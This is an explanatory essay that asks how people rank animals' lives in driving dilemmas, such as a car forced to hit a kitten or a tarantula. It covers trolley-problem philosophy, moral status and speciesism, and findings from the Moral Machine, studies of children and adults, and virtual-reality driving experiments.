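# Kittens, tarantulas and self-driving cars: how people rank animals' lives and what machines should do about it

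## The driving dilemma and the questions it raises about animals

A driving dilemma is an imagined case in which a vehicle must hit one of two parties and someone has to choose which. The parties are usually people, but they can also be animals. In one example, a car's brakes have failed, and a kitten sits in one lane and a giant tarantula, a hairy ground-living spider about as wide as a dinner plate, in the other. The car will hit and kill one of them. No people are in danger.

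Most people would probably save the kitten, and many would find the choice easy, but explaining it is harder. A driver who thinks kittens feel more pain than spiders and a driver who simply cannot bear spiders will steer the same way, and their disagreement will show only if the details of the case change. The subject therefore draws on moral philosophy, psychology and the science of animal minds and, since computers began to drive cars, on engineering and traffic law.

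### From the tram to the car

The case descends from the trolley problem, which began as a side example in an argument about abortion. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, imagined a runaway tram whose driver can only choose between two tracks, one with five workmen on it and the other with one. Whoever is on the chosen track will die. Foot compared the driver with a judge who can stop a mob from killing five hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Both would sacrifice one life to save five, yet most people think the driver should steer towards the one man and are appalled at the judge.

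Foot explained the difference by distinguishing negative duties, which forbid injuring others, from positive duties, which require aiding them. She considered negative duties generally stricter. The judge would have to injure one person to aid others. The driver will injure somebody whatever happens, so Foot concluded that he should do the least injury possible.

Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, found Foot's account attractive but too simple. In one case, the driver has fainted and a passer-by is standing next to a switch. A passer-by who does nothing kills nobody and merely lets five people die. Foot's account therefore implies that it is wrong to throw the switch and kill one person, but Thomson thought it permissible. (Thomson later took that back, according to Lillehammer, in *The Trolley Problem*, a collection of essays with the same title.) A surgeon, by contrast, may not cut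 up a healthy visitor to save five patients who need organs. One difference is that the surgeon needs the visitor to save the five, whereas the passer-by could save the five even if the lone workman vanished from the side track. Thomson doubted that this was the whole explanation, since it gives the wrong result when the side track loops back and the workman's body stops the trolley.

These ideas help little in the case of the kitten and the tarantula. The driver kills an animal either way, so the difference between killing and letting die does not help. The driver also isn't using the spider to save the kitten, since the kitten would survive just the same if the spider wandered off the road. The numbers are equal, one against one. The only remaining difference is who the victims are, which Thomson had set aside with the phrase "other things being equal". Thomson allowed that the five men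 on the track might turn out to be Mafia members who had tied the sixth man down, and then it would be better for the trolley to hit the five. In a driving dilemma, the choice depends entirely on this kind of difference between the victims. Foot's rule to do the least injury still applies, but someone has to decide which injury is the lesser.

In the strict sense, as Lillehammer explains, a trolley problem arises from a pair of cases with equal harms that most people judge differently. The kitten and the tarantula don't make a trolley problem in that sense, but driving dilemmas fit a looser one, which covers any simplified case with few actors, few options and fixed outcomes. The best-known collection of driving dilemmas is the Moral Machine, an online survey that gathered 40 million decisions about what a self-driving car should do, as Awad, Dsouza and colleagues report in *The Moral Machine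 experiment*. Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* described its scenarios as a straight choice between two groups of victims, without having to shove anyone into harm's way.

The fixed outcomes are artificial, as Foot saw, since a real man in a tunnel might find a foothold on the wall and cling on. A real kitten might bolt, and a car can pass over a spider without a wheel touching it. Thought experiments exclude such luck on purpose. If the spider were more likely to survive under the car, a driver could aim at it for that reason alone, and the choice would not show how the driver values the two animals.

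### Six reasons for one answer

At least six reasons could lead someone to save the kitten:

1. The kitten feels more, so the collision would hurt or frighten it more.
2. The kitten loses more by dying, because its life would have contained more that was good for it.
3. Somebody loves the kitten and would grieve for it.
4. The kitten is attractive.
5. The spider is frightening or disgusting.
6. The spider seems dangerous.

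A driver can have all six reasons at once, but they are of different kinds. Pain and loss happen to the animal, and grief happens to a person. Beauty, fear and disgust depend on who is looking, and a spider collector may feel neither fear nor disgust. Danger is a factual claim about what the spider would do if it lived, and the claim can be false. A frightened driver who learns that the spider cannot harm anyone should stop believing it is dangerous, but may still be just as afraid.

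Changing the details of the case separates the possible reasons for saving the kitten. If the kitten is a stray that nobody will miss, and a driver still saves it without hesitation, then an owner's love was not necessary to the choice. If, in addition, the tarantula has an owner, such as a child who has kept it for years and is watching from the pavement, grief becomes a reason to save the spider. A driver who had appealed to the kitten's loving family must then either save the tarantula or admit to having had another reason for choosing the kitten.

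Comparing the kitten with an ugly cat tests how much beauty affects people's choices, but only if the cat is as young and healthy as the kitten, since an old or sick cat also has less life to lose. Changing what the car does to the animal similarly separates pain from the loss of a future. If the car will kill either animal before it can feel anything, pain gives no reason to prefer one to the other, but the loss of a future still might. If the car will only injure the animal, and it will recover completely, it still feels pain but doesn't lose its future.

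If the tarantula belongs to an endangered species, its death may matter more because of the species itself or the species' role in its ecosystem. The individual spider feels no more and loses no more than a common one. Someone who switches to saving the rare spider has therefore not decided that it matters more than the kitten for its own sake.

Changing one detail of the dilemma at a time can't rule out that detail's influence. A driver might save the kitten when it is a stray, when it is ugly, and when the spider is known to be harmless, yet still be influenced by love, beauty and danger. Any one of these may be enough to decide the choice, so removing them singly never changes the answer. A proper test has to remove several together. It also has to make the person believe the new description, which is not easy when the spider is a tarantula the size of a plate and is described as harmless.

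### Standing, sentience and species

Moral standing, which many philosophers call moral status, is the degree to which a being's interests count morally for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* gives the example that an animal has moral status if there is some reason to avoid its suffering for the animal's sake, whatever the effects on anyone else. If a kitten's death mattered only because its owner would cry, the owner would have moral standing but the kitten would not.

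Sentience is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. Many philosophers think it is enough for moral standing, and utilitarians, who judge acts by the good and bad they produce for everyone affected, think it is what matters. On this view, the first question about the tarantula is whether being hit by a car feels like anything to it. Spiders are arthropods, a group that also includes insects and crabs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Status of Animals* reports that some philosophers defend the moral status of arthropods, but that there is considerable uncertainty about whether animals as distant from humans as insects are sentient. Several authors reply that people should err on the side of caution where sentience is in doubt.

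Speciesism means giving a being's interests more or less weight because of its species alone. Richard Ryder, the British psychologist who coined the word, had in mind people who favour their own species, and the philosopher Peter Singer popularised it in the same sense. That sense is too narrow to cover favouring a kitten over a tarantula, since neither is human. *Speciesism in Natural Language Processing Research* (2024) uses a wider definition, under which speciesism is unjustified worse treatment of those outside "a certain species", whichever species that is. But this makes speciesism wrong by definition, and whether species alone can ever be a good reason for worse treatment is one of the points in dispute, so it is better to use the word neutrally and argue separately about whether speciesism is wrong.

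A driver is a speciesist if they would save the kitten merely because it is a cat, even if the tarantula had the same capacities for pain and pleasure and as much to lose. Saving the kitten because it would suffer more is not speciesist, even though the choice follows the line between species. Jeremy Bentham, the eighteenth-century founder of utilitarianism, wrote that people might one day see the number of an animal's legs and the hairiness of its skin as poor reasons for abandoning it to a tormentor. His remark applies especially well to a tarantula, which has eight legs and a hairy body.

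A relational duty arises from a relationship, such as ownership or care, rather than from the other being's capacities. Parents have a special duty to their own children, though a stranger's child has the same moral standing. Similarly, the tarantula's owner may have a reason to save it that a passing driver does not. Some philosophers extend the idea to whole classes of animals. In *Zoopolis*, Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka argue that all sentient animals have the same basic right not to be killed, but that humans owe further duties to domesticated animals, including protection from harm, because humans made them dependent. These further duties would seem to cover a stray kitten but not a wild tarantula. A tarantula in a terrarium is hard to classify because it is captive and dependent but does not belong to a domesticated species.

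Given these distinctions, there can be more reason to save the kitten even if it does not have higher moral standing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral status gives the example of a person and a rabbit. If the person would lose far more by dying, that alone could explain why one should save the person first, even if the two have equal standing. The same could be true of a kitten and a spider.

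### Three questions that people run together

What people prefer, whether they are right to prefer it, and what a machine should do are separate questions, and answering one does not by itself answer another.

The first question is empirical, but it has more than one answer because people do not always do what they say they would. *Utilitarianism for Animals, Kantianism for People?* (Caviola, Kahane and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which participants faced two cages wired to an electric shock machine, one holding five mice and the other holding one. The five mice would receive a painful shock unless the participant pressed a button to send the current to the other cage. Eighty-four per cent pressed it, but when the researchers only described the situation, 66 per cent said they would.

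The second question calls for moral argument, because even a preference that everyone shared could rest on disgust or on a false belief about venom. Herzog (2025), in *Are humans natural speciesists?*, mentions an activist, Joan Dunayer, who would toss a coin to decide whether to save a puppy or a child from a burning building, and who wants wasps to have a legal right to life. As Herzog says, few people agree with Dunayer, but that is not an argument against tossing the coin.

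The answers to the first two questions affect the third but don't settle it. Even if everybody rightly prefers the kitten, a car might do better without any rule that ranks animals, if its cameras often confuse one small shape with another or if swerving puts people at risk. Engineers might also have a reason to respect a preference that is mere squeamishness, if the public has a fair claim to decide how cars behave on public roads.

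Awad and colleagues presented their survey as a way to measure what society expects of machines. They offered this answer to the first question as help with the third. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan who was not involved in the work, worried that readers would take the study as "telling us how to implement a decision process for a self-driving car" (Valley News, 2018).

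### Two animals, or an animal and a person

Most research on driving dilemmas with animals in them sets an animal against a person. Such choices are a poor guide to how people would choose between a kitten and a tarantula, partly because the preference for people is so strong that it hides any preferences among animals. Herzog describes a 1993 study that included a choice between one man and the last five mountain gorillas on Earth. The researchers concluded that valuing human life over animal life was the most powerful moral principle they had found. Even Tom Regan, a leading philosopher of animal rights, would have thrown a million dogs out of a lifeboat to save four people. Answers like these show that gorillas and dogs rank below humans, but not how gorillas, dogs and spiders rank among themselves.

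A relationship with an animal can weaken the preference for saving people. In another study that Herzog reports, the great majority of participants would save a foreign tourist rather than a dog from a runaway bus. When the dog was their own pet, 30 per cent of the men and 45 per cent of the women said they would let the bus hit the tourist. Ownership could plausibly have a stronger effect when the other life is a kitten's rather than a human's, which makes the pet tarantula a serious test case.

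People also seem to apply different rules when only animals are at stake. The philosopher Robert Nozick discussed, without fully endorsing, the slogan "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". On this view, one may trade animals' lives against each other for the best total result, but each person has a protection that such calculations cannot override. Thomson thought it permissible to kill one chicken to save five chickens. In ten studies with 4,662 participants, Caviola and colleagues found that ordinary opinion partly matches the slogan. Participants accepted harming a few to save many more readily when everyone involved was an animal than when everyone was human, but they did not judge harm to animals by the total result alone. They were most reluctant to harm humans, followed by dogs, chimpanzees, pigs and inanimate objects.

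Intelligence does not easily explain why dogs should rank above chimpanzees, and the authors found that greater mental capacities did not remove the gap between humans and animals. However, their dilemmas mostly concern harming a few to save many. They support the claim that the rules against harm are looser for animals, but they do not show which of two individual animals of different species people would save.

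Someone who saves a person before a dog can defend the choice by appealing to loyalty towards fellow humans. A driver choosing between a kitten and a tarantula cannot make that appeal, because the driver belongs to neither species. Any defence of that choice has to rest on what the animals can feel or lose, what somebody owes them, or how the death of one would affect others.

The Moral Machine does not provide the missing comparison because its animals, as Herzog notes, were always dogs or cats. Other studies offer only indirect evidence of what people would do about the tarantula and why. They include research on attitudes to different species and field experiments in which researchers put fake animals on a road and record what drivers do.

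## What people say a car should do

The Moral Machine is the largest survey of what people want a self-driving car to do when someone has to die. Respondents usually let the car kill a dog or a cat to save a human. The way the website put its questions together affects how often they make this choice and whether they make it for every human.

### How the Moral Machine builds a dilemma

A visitor to the website sees two pictures of a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. In one picture the car stays in its lane, and in the other it swerves. Skulls mark the characters who will die. The visitor clicks on the outcome that seems more acceptable. A session has 13 dilemmas, and at the end the visitor sees a summary of their choices next to other people's.

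Awad and colleagues used 20 characters: a dog, a cat and 18 humans, including a baby in a stroller, an elderly woman, a male doctor, a homeless person and a criminal. A program picked the characters for each dilemma at random, within certain rules. Every session had two dilemmas each about species, age, sex, fitness, social status and the number of victims. The last dilemma could contain any combination of characters on either side.

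In a species dilemma, the program put one to five pets on one side and the same number of humans on the other. It also varied which group the car would hit if it stayed in its lane, whether one group was riding in the car, and whether the pedestrians, human or pet, had a green light, a red light or no light.

People rarely had to choose between animals. The random dilemma could put a cat opposite a dog. Late in the project, the researchers added a small proportion of dilemmas with pets on both sides, but they left those answers out of their main results because including them would have changed what the figures meant.

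### What the figure for species means

The researchers compared preferences using the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which is how much one attribute of a potential victim changes the probability of being spared, averaged over all other attributes. For species, the AMCE is the share of human groups that respondents spared minus the share of pet groups that they spared. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) gives this difference as 0.58, the largest of the nine that the Moral Machine measured.

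A difference does not by itself reveal the two proportions. But if *h* is the probability that respondents spare the humans and *p* is the probability that they spare the pets, then

*h* − *p* = 0.58

*h* + *p* = 1

and so *h* = 0.79 and *p* = 0.21. The second equation holds because every choice spares exactly one side, and because the species dilemmas always put humans opposite pets. Respondents therefore saved the humans about 79 per cent of the time and the pets about 21 per cent of the time.

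These are percentages of decisions, not of people. A fifth of respondents could always be saving the pets, or nearly everyone could be doing so now and then. The result also doesn't mean that people value a human as much as four pets, because the numbers on the two sides were equal. Someone who values a human only slightly more than a dog could save the human every time.

The AMCE also depends on which groups the researchers set against each other. Awad and colleagues calculated that the figure for species, the gap between the survival rates of humans and pets, would have halved to 0.29 if they had given equal weight to dilemmas with pets on both sides or humans on both sides. Whatever the respondent chooses, some pets survive in the first kind of dilemma and some humans die in the second. Giving these dilemmas more weight therefore narrows the gap even if respondents' preferences stay the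 same.

Responses also vary a good deal with the circumstances. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) reanalysed about 15 million Moral Machine decisions between two groups of pedestrians. When the choice was between one man and one dog, 85 per cent of respondents saved the man if he was crossing legally and the dog was in the car's path. Only 66 per cent saved him if he was crossing illegally and was in the car's path himself.

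Agrawal and colleagues also found that the answers to a single dilemma can be badly misleading. In one case, 99.4 per cent of 649 respondents apparently chose to kill four humans to save a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11 and 26 per cent chose to kill the humans. The researchers concluded that the odd result was noise.

### Who answered, and the puzzle of the Southern countries

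The strength of the preference for humans varied by region. Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries into groups whose respondents had similar preferences on all nine measures. They called the three largest groups Western, Eastern and Southern. The Southern group contains the Latin American countries, France, and several territories with French influence. Respondents there still preferred humans to pets, but much less strongly than those in the other two groups.

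This puzzled Herzog, since North Americans and Europeans are more likely than Latin Americans to pamper their dogs and cats. He emailed Azim Shariff, a co-author of the survey, who replied, "We don't have a good explanation for the Southern pet effect." The way the researchers grouped the countries may be part of the difficulty. Respondents in the Southern countries also had unusually strong preferences for saving women and fit people, so a country could be in the group for reasons unrelated to pets. France and Latin America do not necessarily share any one attitude to animals.

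All the respondents had chosen to visit the website, and most were men, college-educated, and in their twenties or thirties. Awad and colleagues tested how much this mattered by reweighting the American answers to match the census for age, sex, income and education. The strongest preferences barely changed. But as the researchers point out, reweighting works only if, for example, the older women who played the game think like the older women who did not. People who choose to answer questions about whom a car should kill may differ from others in ways the census does not record.

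### Would people save a dog before a criminal?

Awad and colleagues also ranked the characters one by one. The cat came last, the criminal second to last, and the dog just above the criminal. The ranking does not measure whether people would rather save a dog than a criminal.

For the ranking, the researchers used only the completely random dilemmas in which a character stood alone on one side. The other side might have a single doctor, three dogs or five mixed pedestrians. The researchers calculated how often respondents spared each lone character, compared with how often they spared a lone adult man or woman. Respondents spared a lone cat 16 percentage points less often. Because the dog and the criminal each faced a variety of opponents, one could rank higher even if most respondents would spare the other in a direct choice between the two.

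Agrawal and colleagues tabulated the results when the two did meet. Their tables cover six versions of the dilemma, which differ in who is in the car's path and what the traffic light shows. The tables give separate results for the original Moral Machine respondents and for people the researchers paid to take part in a new experiment on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The averages in the table below weight each version equally.

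| Human facing one dog | Original respondents who saved the human | Paid participants who saved the human |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal | 37–56% (average 47%) | 63–78% (average 69%) |
| Homeless person | 61–82% (average 74%) | 79–90% (average 86%) |
| Ordinary man | 66–85% (average 77%) | 81–91% (average 86%) |

So the headline is barely right about the original respondents, who saved the dog in about 53 per cent of their 16,117 pooled decisions. It is wrong about the paid participants, most of whom saved the criminal in every version.

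It isn't clear why the two groups differ. The paid participants judged 28 dilemmas rather than 13, and the researchers excluded anyone who repeatedly failed attention checks. Visitors playing an online game for fun may also have been more willing to run over a cartoon criminal. The difference seems to concern criminals in particular. The paid participants were 22 percentage points more likely than the original respondents to save the criminal, but only nine points more likely to save the ordinary man, although the original respondents already saved the man more often, which left less room for an increase.

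Both groups agreed that a criminal has a weaker claim than other humans. Agrawal and colleagues first tried to predict people's choices with a value-of-life scale, a model that gives each kind of victim one number and predicts choices from the difference between two numbers. They added penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally. The model was then often wrong when a human was crossing illegally in front of the car and an animal was crossing legally in the other lane. The penalties outweighed the human's higher number, so the model predicted that people would kill the human, but most people chose to kill the animal.

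The researchers fixed the model by adding a rule that humans come before animals. The rule worked for most dilemmas but failed when the human was a criminal, so they added an exception. They interpret the exception as dehumanisation, meaning that respondents denied criminals a protection they gave other humans. A wish to punish could produce similar answers, though the researchers think the criminal's low number already accounts for that wish. The website did not say what the criminal had done, so some respondents may have been judging a murderer and others a shoplifter.

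Either way, the comparison is better evidence of how people value criminals than of how they value dogs. The dog ranks far below a homeless person, and nothing in these results suggests that people value dogs above humans in general.

### What happens when people can refuse to choose

The Moral Machine doesn't let people say that both sides deserve equal treatment. The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray, whose experiments Paulo and colleagues discuss, suspected that this made people state preferences they would rather not express. When participants had to choose whether a self-driving car should save children or elderly people, 96 per cent chose the children. When they could also choose equal treatment, 77 per cent did, and only 22 per cent chose the children.

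The wording exaggerated the effect. Equality was the only answer that did not mention killing, so some participants may have thought that nobody would die if they chose it. When Bigman and Gray reworded the question in a second experiment, a majority still chose equality (61 per cent, against 39 per cent who wanted to save the children).

Awad and colleagues replied with unpublished results from their own website. After finishing the dilemmas, 585,531 visitors could move sliders to correct the website's summary of their preferences. One slider ran between humans and pets, and a visitor who wanted equal treatment could put it in the middle. Nearly everyone moved at least one slider, but the preference for humans over pets remained strong.

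This is reasonably good evidence that forced choice did not create the preference for humans, though Paulo and colleagues suspect that people were reluctant to contradict the choices they had just made. But most people think it wrong to rank humans by age or sex, and far fewer think it wrong to rank humans above dogs, so there is less reason to expect them to hide a preference by choosing equal treatment when a dog is involved.

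It is harder to guess what people would do with such an option when both victims are animals. "Equal treatment" could mean that the car ignores what the victims are and stays in its lane, or that it chooses at random. Paulo and colleagues observe that choosing at random has a serious drawback when the groups differ in size, because the car will kill the larger group about half the time. This drawback doesn't arise with one kitten and one tarantula, so some people might be happy to let chance decide, while others would think it absurd to give a tarantula the same chance of survival as a kitten.

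The Moral Machine also makes every death certain. Its designers had icons for injury and for an unknown outcome but used them only in a part of the website where visitors create their own dilemmas. The main results therefore don't show whether people would accept a small risk to a person to avoid certain death for a dog. Critics complain that people's intuitions about cases so far from ordinary experience are unreliable. Paulo and colleagues think the most promising defence is to compare answers to pairs of cases that differ in one respect. A stable difference between the answers needs explaining even if neither case is realistic. This artificiality is one reason other researchers have put people behind the wheel in virtual reality.

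### How firmly adults put humans first

Several smaller studies vary the choice to test what it takes to make people save the animal. The dilemma of one man against the last five mountain gorillas comes from Petrinovich, O'Neill and Jorgensen (1993), whose work Herzog summarises. The gorillas outnumber the man and their species would go extinct, which ought to give people about as strong a reason to save animals as any realistic case could. The researchers tested hundreds of people in several countries and still found that people put human life first.

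Ownership has more effect. In the runaway bus dilemma (Topolski et al., 2013), the choice is always between the same foreign tourist and a dog, so only the participant's relationship with the dog can change the answer. An owner who saves their dog doesn't necessarily think that dogs matter as much as humans, since the same owner might save the tourist over somebody else's dog.

*Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do* (Wilks and Caviola, 2021) tested how many animals people would trade for a human. Researchers told 207 American children aged five to nine and 222 American adults that two boats were sinking, that nobody aboard could swim, and that they could save only one boat. One boat held one human, and the other held one, two, ten or a hundred dogs or pigs. Other dilemmas put one animal in one boat and more than one human in the other. Participants could also answer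 that they couldn't decide.

When one human faced one animal, the two age groups answered very differently:

| Choice | Children who saved the human | Children who saved the animal | Adults who saved the human | Adults who saved the animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One human or one dog | 35% | 28% | 85% | 8% |
| One human or one pig | 57% | 18% | 93% | 3% |

When one boat held a human and the other held 100 dogs, 71 per cent of the children chose to save the dogs, while 61 per cent of the adults chose to save the human. The researchers wrote in their summary that "almost all adults" would save one human over 100 dogs or pigs. That is too strong, at least for dogs, because nearly four in ten adults either chose the dogs or could not decide.

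Numbers mattered even more to adults in a later study in Spain. In *Becoming Speciesist*, Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025) asked 91 adults to choose between one person and five monkeys. The adults leaned slightly towards the monkeys when the person and the monkeys were described as equally clever and able to speak and plan for the future. They were evenly divided when neither the person nor the monkeys could do those things. The principle that humans come first is thus very strong in choices between one human and one animal, but many adults do not treat it as absolute.

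The preference for humans is also weaker among people who have regular contact with animals. Wilks and Caviola scored participants from about −15, for always putting the dogs first, to about 15, for always putting the humans first. Children who were regularly around dogs averaged −2.3, and other children averaged 2.4. Among adults, the averages were 9.1 and 11.8. Living with a dog may not change people's priorities, since families who already care more about dogs are more likely to have one.

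### Why children answer differently

To check whether the children had misunderstood or had simply picked the fuller boat, Wilks and Caviola asked them to choose between one human and ten plates. Leaving out the children who saved the plates did not change the pattern. In a second study, they asked 61 children which boat a "Mr. X" who always does the right thing would save. Those children also put humans first far less often than adults did, so their answers reflected what they thought was right and not just a fondness for dogs.

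Although children and adults disagreed about whom to save, the children did not have an inflated idea of what dogs are like. They rated humans, dogs and pigs much as adults did for intelligence and for the capacity to feel pain, sadness and fear.

Wilks and Caviola infer that adults have learned from society to strongly prioritize humans over animals. Young children in cities mostly meet animals as pets and story characters, and many know little about slaughterhouses or laboratories. As they discover how adults use animals, they may absorb the belief that humans are special. Children's priority for humans did not increase between the ages of five and nine, so the researchers suggest that it grows in adolescence.

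Herzog accepts that socialisation is part of the explanation but adds that children's brains are immature. The capacity for abstract thought begins to rise sharply at around 11 or 12. Herzog uses the psychologist Joshua Greene's comparison of moral judgement to a camera with a quick, emotional automatic mode and a slow, deliberate manual one. Herzog suggests that adults can override their affection for a dog by reasoning about what the two lives are worth, while young children mostly cannot.

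Herzog's main evidence is an experiment by Caviola and Capraro (2020), in which adults chose between saving a human and saving a very bright chimpanzee. Participants told to rely on logic were more likely to save the human than those told to follow their feelings. In a second study, participants divided $100 between a charity for humans and a charity for animals, and those steered towards logic gave more to the human charity.

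The experiment shows that deliberation makes adults favour humans more, but either explanation could account for this. An adult who stops to think may work out that a human has more to lose, or may merely remember a rule, taught by society, that humans come first. Herzog treats the adults' answer as the more sophisticated one, whereas activists who object to speciesism would call it a learned prejudice. The experiment can't settle that disagreement, because participants' answers show what they concluded, not whether they reasoned well.

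The age at which people's views of animals change also doesn't show what causes the change. Herzog cites a study by McGuire and colleagues, who found that people aged 18 to 21 thought about animals much as older adults do, while children aged 9 to 11 did not. *Reasoning to Justify Eating Animals Varies With Age* reports that the children, who lived in the United Kingdom, considered it less acceptable to eat animals and were more likely to class farm animals as pets than as food. The shift thus seems to happen between about 11 and 18. Abstract thinking develops in those years, but young people also learn a great deal then about how adults treat animals.

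Caviola, Wilks and colleagues tested whether adults instead favour humans because they care more than children do about intelligence. They told children and adults in the United States and Spain a story in which magical snow had made some people and some monkeys very clever and others much less so. All the characters could feel the same emotions and pain. The researchers then presented pairs of drowning characters and asked which one to save.

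Adults still tended to save a clever person over an equally clever and equally sentient monkey. On a scale from −1 (saving the person) to 1 (saving the monkey), American adults averaged −0.62 and American children −0.14, while Spanish adults averaged −0.60 and Spanish children −0.18. Neither intelligence nor sentience explains adults' stronger preference for the person, since the person and the monkey were equal in both. The researchers conclude that adults are more speciesist than children, though other differences, such as a belief that humans live longer, could have played a part.

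Some findings about children come from direct questions rather than dilemmas. In *The developmental origins of moral concern*, researchers asked children how much they cared about 24 kinds of beings and things. Older children cared more than younger ones about sick children and less about cats. This does not show that children's preference for kittens over spiders fades with age, because their concern for spiders might fall just as fast.

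### Harming a few animals to save many

In the first of their studies on "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people", Caviola and colleagues measured how much looser people's rules against harm are for animals than for humans. They described a virus that would kill 100 individuals. The only way to develop a vaccine was to infect ten healthy individuals, who would otherwise have lived. Each of the 905 American participants read about one species and rated infecting the ten from 1 (absolutely wrong) to 7 (absolutely right).

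The average rating was 2.85 when the victims were humans. For animals, the averages ranged from 4.33 for pandas to 4.85 for pigs, just on the permissible side of neutral. When the researchers asked how many lives the plan would have to save to justify killing the ten, 65 per cent of those who read about humans said it could never be right. For animals, the figure ranged from 25 per cent for pigs to 39 per cent for squirrels.

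A strict utilitarian would approve of the plan for every species, because it saves far more lives than it takes. If people were utilitarians about animals, the ratings for animals should have been close to 7. Caviola and colleagues conclude that people apply the same kind of moral constraint to humans and animals, but apply it more weakly the less they value the victim. They attribute this partly to emotion, since participants found the thought of harming an animal less unpleasant than the thought of harming a human, especially if they believed the animal would suffer less.

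Beliefs about suffering are only part of the explanation. *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?*, a review of this research, reports that people give humans more protection than animals even when the human can no longer suffer. The review concludes that the simplest explanation is species membership itself. This is well supported as a claim about how people think.

The differences among the animals were small. Participants were more reluctant to harm dogs or pandas than pigs, but no other differences were statistically reliable. Chimpanzees scored the same as dogs. The researchers had included squirrels because they are smaller and less intelligent than the other animals, yet participants protected them about as much as chimpanzees. Squirrels should have come last if people ranked animals by intelligence.

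### What the surveys reveal about choices between animals

Researchers can infer how people rank two animals without asking them to choose between the two. If people save a human over a pig more readily than they save a human over a dog, they presumably value the dog more. Wilks and Caviola found this pattern in both children and adults. In Poland, Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues (2024) set humans against dogs and chimpanzees in dilemmas about preventing harm and providing snacks. Children and adults prioritised humans over chimpanzees more than humans over dogs, which suggests that they favoured a common pet over the animal that most resembles humans.

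Comparing a kitten and a tarantula each with a human, though, would hide most of the difference between them, because people prefer to save humans. Only 8 per cent of American adults saved even one dog over one human, and 3 per cent saved one pig. A ranking inferred this way may also fail when people choose directly between the two animals, as it did with the dog and the criminal.

Caviola, Wilks and colleagues tested the effect of intelligence directly by making participants choose between a clever monkey and a less clever one. Spanish and American adults tended to save the clever monkey, as did Spanish children, but American children had no clear preference. Intelligence can therefore influence a choice between two animals that are otherwise alike. A kitten and a tarantula differ in almost every other way too, so this evidence alone does not show that people prefer the kitten because of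 its intelligence.

*How children and adults value different animal lives* (Henseler Kozachenko and Piazza, 2021) asked 241 children aged six to ten and 152 adults to rate a range of animals on seven characteristics, then rank them in the order they would save them with a medicine. The choice was only among animals, so participants could not settle it by putting humans first. Because the same people gave both the ratings and the ranking, the researchers could examine which characteristics were associated with a higher ranking.

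## What drivers do in simulators and on real roads

People who answer a survey can take their time and know that no animal will die, whereas a driver on a real road has a few seconds to decide and may kill a live animal. To get closer to real driving, some researchers have put people in a virtual car and made them choose what to hit. Others have run decoy studies, leaving fake animals on real roads and recording what drivers do. Drivers in the simulator have to hit something, as in a driving dilemma, but drivers on the road can nearly always miss the decoy, so one who deliberately runs over a rubber spider is not doing it to avoid a greater loss.

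### A virtual road with two lanes

Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017), in *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, had 105 people drive a virtual car. Most were university students or visitors to a philosophy conference, so some probably already knew the trolley problem. Each participant wore a headset and drove down a suburban road until two obstacles appeared out of the fog, one in each lane. They could change lanes with the arrow keys but could not brake. The controls stopped working about 15 metres before impact, so nobody could avoid choosing by zigzagging. The screen went black just before the collision. Participants did nine trials with four seconds to decide and nine with one second.

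The 17 obstacles were inanimate objects, animals, single humans, and groups of humans and animals. The researchers also used an empty lane as a check. The animals included a goat, a boar, a deer and a dog, the only common pet.

The researchers grouped the obstacles by how often participants spared them. When participants had four seconds to choose, these groups exactly matched everyday categories. Groups of humans and animals ranked highest, followed by single humans, animals, objects and the empty lane. Participants spared the dog more often than any other animal.

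The order of the other three animals is less clear. In direct comparisons, participants favoured the goat over the boar, the boar over the deer, and the deer over the goat. This cycle may mean very little, because the researchers analysed only about six decisions per pair at each speed (909 decisions across the 153 possible pairs of the 17 obstacles and the empty lane). If one or two participants had chosen differently, any of these results could have reversed.

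### One number for each obstacle

The researchers wanted to know whether a value-of-life scale could predict the choices. If two obstacles A and B have the values vA and vB, then leaving aside any preference for a lane,

P(save A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(vA − vB)))

where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Two obstacles with the same value have an even chance of being spared. If A's value is one higher than B's, drivers should save A about 73 per cent of the time, and if it is three higher, about 95 per cent.

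When drivers had four seconds to decide, a boy had a value of 2.76 and a man 2.12. The difference is 0.64, so the model predicts that drivers will save the boy rather than the man with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.64)), or about 65.5 per cent of the time.

The formula uses only the differences between values, so adding ten to every value would not change its predictions. We therefore can't conclude from the values that a boy is worth 1.3 men. As with the Moral Machine's percentages, a large difference does not necessarily reflect strong feelings.

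Sütfeld and colleagues compared three models. The pairing model has one number for every pair of obstacles, so it can represent a circle like the one among the goat, the boar and the deer. The obstacle model is the value-of-life scale, with one number per obstacle. The cluster model has one number per category and treats all animals as equal. Each model also allows for a preference for the left or right lane and for the car's starting lane.

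The researchers tested the models by cross-validation. They fitted each model to nine tenths of the decisions, used it to predict the remaining tenth, and repeated this until they had predicted every decision.

| Model | Numbers to estimate | Correct predictions, four seconds | Correct predictions, one second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing | 155 | 89.3% | 78.8% |
| Obstacle | 20 | 91.6% | 80.8% |
| Cluster | 7 | 91.2% | 80.5% |

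The pairing model did worst because it has so many parameters that it fits chance patterns in the data, which do not recur in new decisions. The obstacle and cluster models did about equally well, but the cluster model scored better on a standard statistical criterion that penalises extra parameters. The researchers therefore rejected their hypothesis that distinctions within a category would improve the predictions.

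If the cluster model were a complete explanation, only the lanes would affect a driver's choice between a kitten and a tarantula. Participants who had four seconds were somewhat reluctant to change lanes, and the size of that effect implies that a driver facing two equally valued animals would stay in the same lane about 62 per cent of the time.

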